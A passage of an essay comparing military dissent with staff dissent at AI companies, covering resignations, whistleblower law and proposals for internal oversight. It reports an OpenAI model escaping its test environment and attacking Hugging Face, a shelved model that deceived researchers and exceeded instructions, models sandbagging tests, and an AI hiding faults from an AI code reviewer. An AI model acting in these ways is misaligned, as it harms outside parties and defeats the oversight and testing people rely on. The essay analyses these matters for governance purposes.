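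Survey evidence supports part of both cases. Golby, Feaver and Dropp found in survey experiments that opposition from senior military leaders lowered public support for sending troops abroad by about seven points, while their endorsement raised it by about three. A protest resignation could therefore change a political debate, which is why Kohn and Feaver worry about it. Krebs, Ralston and Rapport reported in *No Right to Be Wrong* that a surprisingly large share of Americans want civilians to defer to the military. If officers resigned often, many voters might side with them against elected leaders.

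Resignations in protest are very rare among American generals, and most who leave over a disagreement do so quietly. General Ronald Fogleman retired early as Air Force chief in 1997 after losing confidence in his civilian superiors, but explained why only years later. In October 2025 Admiral Alvin Holsey announced he would leave Southern Command about two years early, reportedly after disagreements over strikes on suspected drug boats. He gave no public reason. Leaving quietly protects an officer from accusations of politicking, but it gives Congress nothing to act on. Lawmakers can partly make up for this by calling the officer to testify, as they did with Admiral Denfeld in 1949. The officer can then answer truthfully without campaigning.

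The arguments against resigning and for deferring to a service's leaders are both weaker when a decision will soon be irreversible. Even then, asking to testify before the decision takes effect would probably do more good than resigning afterward.

### Retired officers in public

In April 2006 a group of retired generals, including Anthony Zinni, called on Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to resign over the Iraq war. President Bush refused to dismiss him, and Rumsfeld left only after Republicans lost the November elections. The generals had commanded troops or planned operations in the region, so voters had good reason to want their opinion.

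Critics reply that the public listens to a retired general because of the rank, which belongs to the institution. Civilians may wonder whether serving officers share the retired ones' views and are waiting until they retire to express them. After two retired generals spoke at the party conventions of 2016, Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that they had made it harder for serving officers to keep the trust of elected leaders. A 2012 study by Golby, Dropp and Feaver for the Center for a New American Security found that military endorsements of presidential candidates had modest effects, mainly on independent voters, which suggests that endorsements may damage trust without winning many votes.

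Dempsey's objection applies much better to endorsing a candidate than to criticising a plan. Chowder II opposed a reorganisation of the Marine Corps, a subject on which its members were experts, without supporting a party. If retired officers were barred from such arguments, Congress would hear mostly from the people who had drawn up the plan, since serving officers can't campaign against it.

Financial interests are a better reason for suspicion. In 2008 the New York Times revealed that many of the retired officers who analysed the Iraq war on television had ties to military contractors, and that the Pentagon had given them private briefings and talking points. Viewers heard their ranks but usually not their business interests. A retired general who opposes scrapping a tank or an aircraft may sit on the board of the company that maintains it, and one who favours drones may advise a firm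 that makes them. Listing such ties beside the general's rank would not harm an honest critic.

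## Internal dissent at AI companies: the known cases

Objections to an AI company's decisions come mostly from its own people, because no legislature votes on whether it publishes a model or sells control of itself to investors, whereas Congress can forbid the Air Force to retire an aircraft. Staff have written open letters and resigned, and one board tried to remove a chief executive. These disputes most closely resemble the military ones when the company could not easily reverse its decision.

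### How hard each decision is to undo

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training, cannot take them back. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's help, and a company that regrets publishing can only withhold later versions. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research led to today's AI, explained in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that users can delete the code containing the safety checks or retrain the model until its safety training no longer works. He also sees benefits in publishing weights, since his own group uses published models for safety research and publication spreads power more widely.

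Changing who controls a company is nearly as permanent. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, and by September it was reportedly hoping for a valuation of almost $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). OpenAI was preparing its own public offering at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Founders who gave up control at such prices could hardly afford to buy it back.

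Handing research to AI systems gets harder to reverse with time, even though a company can switch the systems off. Researchers who stop designing experiments lose practice, and the company comes to depend on software that no employee has read closely. A company that went back to human researchers would fall behind any rival that didn't. Companies also tend to make this change gradually, so staff have no obvious moment to object.

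A company can move computing power from safety research to faster development and back within days. A safety team is harder to rebuild, because researchers who lose their resources often leave and take their knowledge with them. OpenAI broke up its main long-term safety team in 2024, but in August 2026 it shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

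A company can restore a weakened safety commitment on paper in an afternoon, but by then it may have trained a model that the old commitment would have ruled out, and competitors may have weakened theirs too. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might loosen its requirements if a rival released a risky system without similar safeguards. Companies now have less room to change their written commitments quietly, because California and the European Union regulate them, and OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how it meets both sets of rules.

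Military contracts are usually the easiest to leave because they expire, but a government can punish a supplier that tries to set limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### Cases from 2018 to 2025

| Case | What the objectors opposed | How they objected | Their evidence | Result |
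|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Analysing drone video for the Pentagon (Project Maven) | A letter with thousands of signatures, and about a dozen resignations | Mainly a moral argument | Google let the contract end and promised not to build AI for weapons |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Sam Altman's leadership | Dismissed him | None made public at the time | He was back within five days |
| OpenAI safety staff, May 2024 | Low priority for safety research | Resigned and explained why online | Their own experience | OpenAI broke up the team |
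| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Contracts that kept staff from criticising their companies | An open letter from 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The exit terms, already in the press | OpenAI had just stopped enforcing its terms; the letter's other requests remained open |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Ending control by its non-profit parent | Former staff wrote to state officials and filed a court brief | The company's founding promises | The non-profit kept control |

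The Google staff won quickly because Google competed hard for engineers and the contract was small. The Pentagon gave the work to other companies. Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025, and that summer it accepted a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million. It had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over its contract with the Israeli government.

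OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the only reason they gave was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Sutskever had compiled a long memorandum of evidence against Altman, but the staff had not seen it and so could not weigh it.

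In 2023 OpenAI promised its long-term safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said when he left in May 2024 that it had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month Vox revealed that departing staff who would not promise silence could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice within days, since it gave up little by doing so. The Right to Warn letter asked companies for more, including an anonymous way for staff to reach the board and regulators, and a commitment not to retaliate against those who went public after other routes had failed.

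The former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's restructuring chose their audience better than most dissenters, because they appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal powers over the non-profit. They also did so before the change took effect, whereas the retired Marine generals went public only after the tanks had gone. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control. The former employees were one influence among several, and they did not get everything they wanted, as the restructuring went ahead that October and ended the cap on investors' profits.

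### Two disputed decisions in early 2026

Hours after the government broke with Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. Staff and outsiders objected that the contract did too little to prevent surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that he had rushed it, and OpenAI added wording on surveillance within days. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned anyway in March. She thought the company had settled the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons with too little deliberation, though she did not oppose all military work. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out both uses.

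In the same week as the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. It dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that Anthropic stopping by itself would not help anyone. Anthropic's staff do not appear to have publicly opposed the change. They may have agreed with it, or argued against it inside the company and lost.

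### The July statement and the training pause

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its closed environment during a test of its hacking ability and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that automated research might advance AI faster than people could understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

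*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) and other news reports described the statement as a call to slow down. The signatories had asked only for the tools to make a slowdown possible, a request company leaders could accept. Kaplan signed, and so did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, wanted companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

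OpenAI says that after the break-in it paused some training, including part of the training for its Astra model, for two weeks while it tightened its controls. It also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Nolan thought the companies' pauses were partly a response to growing concern among staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* instead gives as reasons the break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

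OpenAI was also rewriting those safety rules just as a model approached their highest threshold. An army that changed the pass mark halfway through a trial would invite suspicion. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power required, so OpenAI was at least adding some precautions that placed a burden on the company. Outsiders could best judge the rewrite by comparing what the old and new rules would each have required for Astra.

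### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that he was quitting the industry. He had worked on making models more capable, first at OpenAI, from 2023, and then at Anthropic for four months. He objected to the race to build AI systems that improve themselves, the most complete form of handing research to AI.

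Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

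He offered his own experience as evidence and cited no documents or particular incident. He told New York magazine that the job had at first felt like any other mathematical research. By the time he left, he was afraid of the next model he would help train, or at the latest the one after it. His remarks come from a Chinese summary of the magazine's interviews with eight former employees, 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. Four months is a short time to judge a company, so his account of Anthropic would have been easy to dismiss if his colleagues had contradicted it.

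Two of them confirmed much of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Posting in a personal capacity, he blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. A serving general who wrote this about their service's main programme would probably be dismissed.

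Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, but it is close to the results of a 2022 survey. The typical machine learning researcher in that survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Executives at both companies have responded to such worries by denying that safety and capability inherently conflict. They argue that more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better, though Nolan notes that the consequences are worse when these models fail to do so.

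Coxon and the colleagues who stayed mostly agree about the danger but disagree about how much harm delay would do. Anthropic's reasoning, as Coxon describes it, is that delay would be very harmful because a less careful company would get there first. OpenAI reasons about its rivals in much the same way, according to 不懂经, so each company gives the other a reason to hurry. If all the companies waited together, most of the harm from delay would disappear. This is why someone can build as fast as possible and also sign a statement asking for a way to slow everyone down.

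Two days after the resignation made news, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was open to a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, connects Altman's statement with the resignations and with reports of AI systems breaking out of their test environments. He doubted that rivals would easily agree. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so slowing down would have had some commercial appeal.

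### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, CNA, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

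The researchers had advantages over the people who resigned. They could point to test results, and they were objecting to one model rather than to the company's strategy. Waiting did OpenAI little harm, because it could train a better version, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Their objection also served the company's commercial interests, since customers don't want software that lies to them. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a failed test, but much weaker evidence that it would listen to staff who thought it should stop racing.

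Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, points out that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a show of caution was useful. But the delay was more than a gesture, because OpenAI was competing hard for customers at the time.

Release would also have been easier to reverse than most decisions here. Astra runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have withdrawn it, though it could not have undone any harm the model had already caused. A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally, and Jain said development had to be safe in both settings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protections when the public does. The company says its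 stricter requirements are slowing releases.

OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. If nobody had spoken to the newspaper, the public might never have known that the researchers' concerns had stopped a release. A researcher who persuades a manager to add a test or postpone a launch by a week usually leaves no public trace, while one who fails may resign and write an essay about it. The known cases therefore probably make internal dissent look less effective than it is, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. State Department officials have the same difficulty when they defend the record of their secret channel.

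### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

Five days after OpenAI's announcement, David Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that he had resigned from the company after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He thought AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear plants have (The News International (2026), *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He blamed the culture more than any missing rule, and repeated this criticism on NPR a week later (Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

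He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow with the systems' abilities (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He cited the Hugging Face break-in.

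This is a strong objection, because the usual case for small-scale trials assumes that the failures will also be small. OpenAI could learn a lot from releasing a chatbot that sometimes gave bad advice, but a system that can break into other companies may do lasting damage before anyone learns from it. Still, the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that OpenAI was by then finding some problems before release. Robinson may have been right about the company's habits over three years but left as they were starting to change.

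OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, but did not address the argument that learning from failures becomes more dangerous as models improve. No change in its launches can be traced to his resignation. NASA's experience after the Columbia accident partly supports his emphasis on culture, since new rules there did not quickly make staff comfortable speaking up.

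Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The reporting does not connect them with Robinson. A company has to protect its secrets, but colleagues who don't know the facts may conclude that speaking up is risky, and outsiders can't tell whether the three were dismissed for leaking or for disagreeing.

### Whether safety staff should leave

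On 8 October Bengio (2026) published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He urged those who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. He argued that safety work inside these companies does not slow the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once played down warnings about his own research so he could keep doing work he loved.

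Bengio conceded that people who stay have access to far more information and resources than outsiders. He rejected the argument that the United States has to get ahead of China and each company's belief that only it can be trusted with the technology. He also had a stake in whether people stayed, because he had founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that stays under human control, and was asking readers to join it or groups like it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

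Hubinger and Marks had already come closest to replying in their answers to Coxon. Both accepted that the danger was real but stayed, and Hubinger defended Anthropic's efforts. Bengio quoted a less flattering explanation for why people stayed, which Coxon had given Time. Coxon thought colleagues had accepted that the race would happen whatever they did, so each tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

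The disagreement is about what a safety researcher's work changes. Leaving might slow the company down if the work mainly makes a dangerous model good enough to sell, but if the work mainly catches models that should not be released, leaving removes the people who would have caught the next one. The shelved Astra model supports staying, because outsiders could not have run those tests before release. Jasper Jackson, also writing in Transformer, thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. The training pauses don't settle the question, since they followed a break-in as well as the staff statement.

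Exit also has the drawback Hirschman described, that the people who stay are less likely to object. But several people who told New York magazine why they had left said managers listened carefully, promised changes and then did not make them. Someone in that position keeps very little influence by staying. A safety researcher who can still stop a release has more reason to stay than one whose reports no longer affect the launch date.

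People who leave can keep working on the problem. 不懂经 mentions former employees who set up AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Independent auditors do not risk losing company shares or displeasing a manager there, but they can examine an unreleased model only if the company or the law gives them access.

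## How far the military lessons apply to AI companies and governments

When the retired Marine generals failed to persuade General Berger, they could go to Congress, which had the power to order an independent review. People who doubt a decision at OpenAI or Anthropic can go to the press or to regulators whose powers are new and mostly untried.

### Where the comparison holds

Nobody can fully test a more capable AI system before building it, just as nobody could test the Marines' island bases before a war with China. AI companies have the advantage that they can run a finished model through thousands of trials, while no army can fight thousands of practice wars. But unlike a tank, a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly or hide what it would otherwise do, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out in a set of proposals for a government-run AI project.

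Berger thought China would not give him time for a pilot, and AI companies think the same about each other. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why the pressure may grow. A company's best models can do some of its researchers' work, so the leading company can use its models to extend its lead. If that is right, delay hurts an AI company more than it hurts most armies. This is a forecast, though, and armed services have often expected a lasting lead from a new weapon that their rivals soon copied.

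Leaders also control the evidence in both cases. Berger's critics could not see his wargames, and Senator Coons has voiced concern that technology companies know much more than regulators about the risks of their products (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problem for governments as an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench bad rules, and waiting may leave the public exposed. Armed services face the same choice, but a regulator also has to get most of its evidence from the company it is regulating.

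### Where companies differ

AI companies move much faster than military services. The Marine Corps needed about twenty months to hand over most of its tanks, while OpenAI shelved one Astra model in late September 2026 and released its successor about seven weeks later. A six-month review is tolerable for a decision about artillery, but a review of an AI model that took as long would often end after the company had already replaced the model.

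Staff at AI companies can leave for a competitor, which a military officer can't do. This option gives them some bargaining power, as Google's engineers showed in 2018, but only against a policy that other companies don't share. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, found the same race there and left the industry.

A Marine colonel's pension does not depend on whether small island bases work, but AI researchers often own shares in their company, so a pause that lowers its value costs them money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

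No legislature votes on an AI company's budget the way Congress votes on the Pentagon's. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request, including more for drones and counter-drone weapons. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. An AI company's investors can also withhold money, but they mostly judge whether their investment will earn a return.

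An AI company's decisions may also harm outsiders who had no say in them. If the island concept fails, Marines will die first and the country would suffer too, but its voters elected the people who approved the plan. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested the model that broke into its systems. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to take more risk than the public would accept, even if its managers are careful and honest.

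### What a company would be giving up

The closest equivalent AI companies have to a proven military force is the ability to stop a system, inspect what it is doing and go back to an earlier one. That ability depends on spare computing power for monitoring, engineers who still understand the code, and researchers who can design an experiment themselves. A fixed supply of computing power constrains a company much as a budget ceiling constrains a military, because computing power used for inspection can't be used for training.

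An old AI model is far easier to keep than tanks because it is a set of files that a company can store for almost nothing. But the company's skills are as perishable as a tank crew's. The Marines announced that they were closing their tank battalions, whereas a company can lose its skills without any announcement.

The comparison fails in three ways. First, Marine tanks had a combat record, while the ability to stop a dangerous AI system is barely tested. The closest thing to a record is the two weeks in 2026 when OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. Second, tanks protect a country from its enemies, whereas a company needs to be able to stop its own product. That ability becomes more valuable as the product improves, while cavalry did not become more valuable as its replacements improved. Third, a company that can stop its own model cannot stop a rival's or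 a stolen copy, whereas the Marines could at least hope to borrow tanks from the Army.

### The law on reporting risks

Staff are often the only people who can see that a company is losing this ability, so it matters a good deal whether they can safely tell someone. The table compares the main protections. SB 53 is California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models. The details come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law; the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*; Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026); and Sayidali and colleagues.

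| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Proposed US federal amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | All employees for breaches of the law, but only staff who handle the most serious risks for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of the law, or a danger from a "catastrophic risk" | Breaches of the Act | Breaches of the law, or a "substantial and specific" danger |
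| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force, with protection against reprisals since 2 August | Not law as of mid-October |

SB 53 sets a high bar for what counts as a catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for safety. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces some of the weaknesses to late amendments that narrowed who was eligible.

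A protected employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The law does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, so it would have done little for Coxon, who announced his objections on X and had worked on making models more capable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) advises that companies may no longer use contracts or policies to prevent protected disclosures.

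The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The employee's right to sue is a better deterrent, because once there is evidence that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have done the same without the report. That rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

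SB 53 also requires each large developer to run an anonymous internal channel for staff reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell its board every quarter what staff reported and how the company responded. This gives staff part of what the "Right to Warn" letter asked for in 2024. But the company does not have to postpone a disputed decision or let anyone independent judge the complaint, so the channel is more like the State Department's, which passes dissent upward, than the nuclear regulator's, which tries to resolve it.

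Outsiders cannot yet tell how well any of this works, because employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will not publish its first anonymised summaries until January 2027. Even a well-founded report may not lead to action, since the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people report breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. According to the legal journal eucrim, the Commission's AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. OpenAI replaced its shelved model in less time than that. But Europe has stronger powers to act on a report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to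 €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The main gap is that a reckless decision may not breach the Act.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025, and it went to a committee. It would give whistleblowers who suffer reprisals reinstatement, back pay and damages, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

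Sayidali and colleagues apply existing law to the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned a government agency. The amendment probably would have, because it covers dangers to the public even when no one has broken a rule.

Another federal bill, the draft Great American AI Act, could weaken the state laws by freezing those on AI development for three years, though it has its own whistleblower protections and would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze would matter beyond California, since New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). A smaller House bill from July, the FRONTIER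 Act, also addresses audits (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

### Proposals for settling disputes inside a project

Whistleblower laws protect the person who objects, but they don't help anyone decide whether the objection is right. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government AI project to have a channel for resolving disputes, modelled on the nuclear regulator's and open to contractors as well as staff. A panel of three people with relevant expertise, probably from the project's internal audit team, would review each case. A surrogate could speak for the dissenter, who would stay anonymous and could appeal.

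A private company could copy most of this. Its managers would probably object that every panel adds people who know the company's secrets, and that a determined critic could hold up work by filing one case after another. The risk to secrecy is real, but employees who can't get a hearing inside have more reason to talk to a newspaper. A short deadline and a ban on refiling the same complaint would prevent most of the delay. Internal auditors also answer to the same leaders as everyone else, and I see no equally good answer to that weakness. Letting the dissenter name one member of the panel would help a little.

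Outside checks mostly begin when a company releases a model, so they can miss systems that it uses only internally. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep their best models in-house for longer as those models become more useful for research. They propose rules on who may use such a system and for what, a technical team to monitor it, and an oversight board to approve its use. The company would also describe the system's abilities and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies before using it. SB 53 covers part of this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

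Companies could reply that these controls would slow their most productive tool and that government agencies leak information. Stix and colleagues would limit disclosure to people with security clearance, and suggest that governments offer energy and better security in exchange. That offer might persuade a company short of electricity, but it would be less likely to persuade one that thinks a rival is a month ahead.

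### Thresholds, pauses and stages

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes deciding in advance which test results would halt development. A lower threshold would trigger a report to the leadership, warning them before a model reached the pause threshold. Like agreeing before a wargame on what would count as failure, this has the weakness that the people who set the threshold can move it. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in 2026 as a model approached their highest level. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its published safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes the change public but doesn't prevent it. A company could go further and let an outside body veto any change made while a model was close to the pause threshold.

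The more serious objection is that a company that pauses alone may lose to a less careful one. Anthropic gave that reason when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. A single government project could apply one set of thresholds to all the work in its country, but it would still have foreign rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a national laboratory to develop ways of checking whether other countries are keeping to an agreement. Until such checks exist, a company could promise to pause if its main competitors did, a weaker promise that it is more likely to keep.

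Under the same proposals, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, much as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would make the final decision. A saboteur could abuse this power, but requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour would limit the damage. A more cautious project could instead let staff request a pause and promise a quick review.

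The project would also commit in stages. Its board would vote before training began, after the main training, before staff used the model, and each time the model gained access to new systems or data. At each point the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe to continue. Steps that were hard to reverse would need a supermajority.

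Critics can fairly object that this gives a minority a veto. On a board of five that needs four votes, any two members can block a step. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep simple majorities for decisions that are easy to undo, which partly answers this objection. But the proposals also require a supermajority to resume training after a pause, so two cautious members could make a temporary halt permanent. The effects of waiting can also be hard to reverse if a rival uses the time. A board could reduce this problem by setting a date for the next vote when it pauses and specifying what evidence would justify resuming.

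Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model far more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Someone who thinks the danger is small will see such pauses as effectively a ban.

### Governments that depend on AI

A defence ministry that disbands crewed squadrons to pay for autonomous weapons is making much the same choice as the Marine Corps. It loses pilots who know when a machine is behaving oddly. Software makes part of the decision easier to undo, since a ministry can update a thousand drones overnight. But shared software also means that a single flaw can disable all of them at once, whereas pilots rarely all make the same mistake together. Keeping some crewed units would therefore be worth more than their share of the fighting suggests.

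Legislators can vote on such weapons, which makes oversight easier than at a private company. Whistleblower protection for the engineers who build them is less certain. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company employee worried about a lawful military use might have to rely on federal contractor rules. Those rules cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove for a system that no one has used in war.

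A central AI project that absorbed the leading companies would give up something larger, the rival teams that now have some reason to expose each other's mistakes. Researchers would have no competitor to join, and their security clearances would limit what they could say after resigning. Most dissent would therefore have to go through the internal channel, and Congress would have to rely on people inside the project for its facts. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts with the power, under an act of Congress, to approve or stop a training run. The Manhattan Project, where scientists who opposed using the atomic bomb on Japan could only petition against it, suggests that an advisory board would be much weaker.

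Government procedures also change slowly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that early choices in governing a technology tend to lock in later ones. This is a reason to create the dissent channel before the project starts.

Some officials want the government to have emergency powers over private companies without taking them over. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, California's governor asked state agencies for advice on kill switches, mandatory outside checks and auditors stationed inside companies (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A government that can shut down a model still needs someone to tell it when to do so, and California's new scheme for accrediting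 auditors is voluntary for now.

### One decision, worked through

In a hypothetical case, an AI company employs 60 engineers to check the code that its AI systems write for training new models. Managers want an AI reviewer to take over so that the engineers can do other work.

The company first works out which steps it can undo. It can run the AI reviewer alongside the engineers and switch it off the same day. But once the 60 engineers have dispersed, rebuilding the team might take a year, and by then the company would depend on code that no person had read.

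Before the test, everyone agrees that the reviewer must find at least 45 of the 50 faults that engineers plant in the code. A reviewer that catches 95 percent of such faults on average would pass about 96 times in 100, and one that catches only 80 percent would pass about 5 times in 100. The reviewer finds 47, so it passes.

One engineer still objects. She thinks the planted faults were too ordinary and the real danger is a fault that another AI system has hidden on purpose. She and the manager write a joint paper, as NASA's rules require, and agree on everything except whether the test was realistic. A panel then has ten working days to report. She chooses one member, the manager chooses another, and the third comes from an outside auditor. The AI reviewer and the engineers keep working in the meantime, so the delay does little harm.

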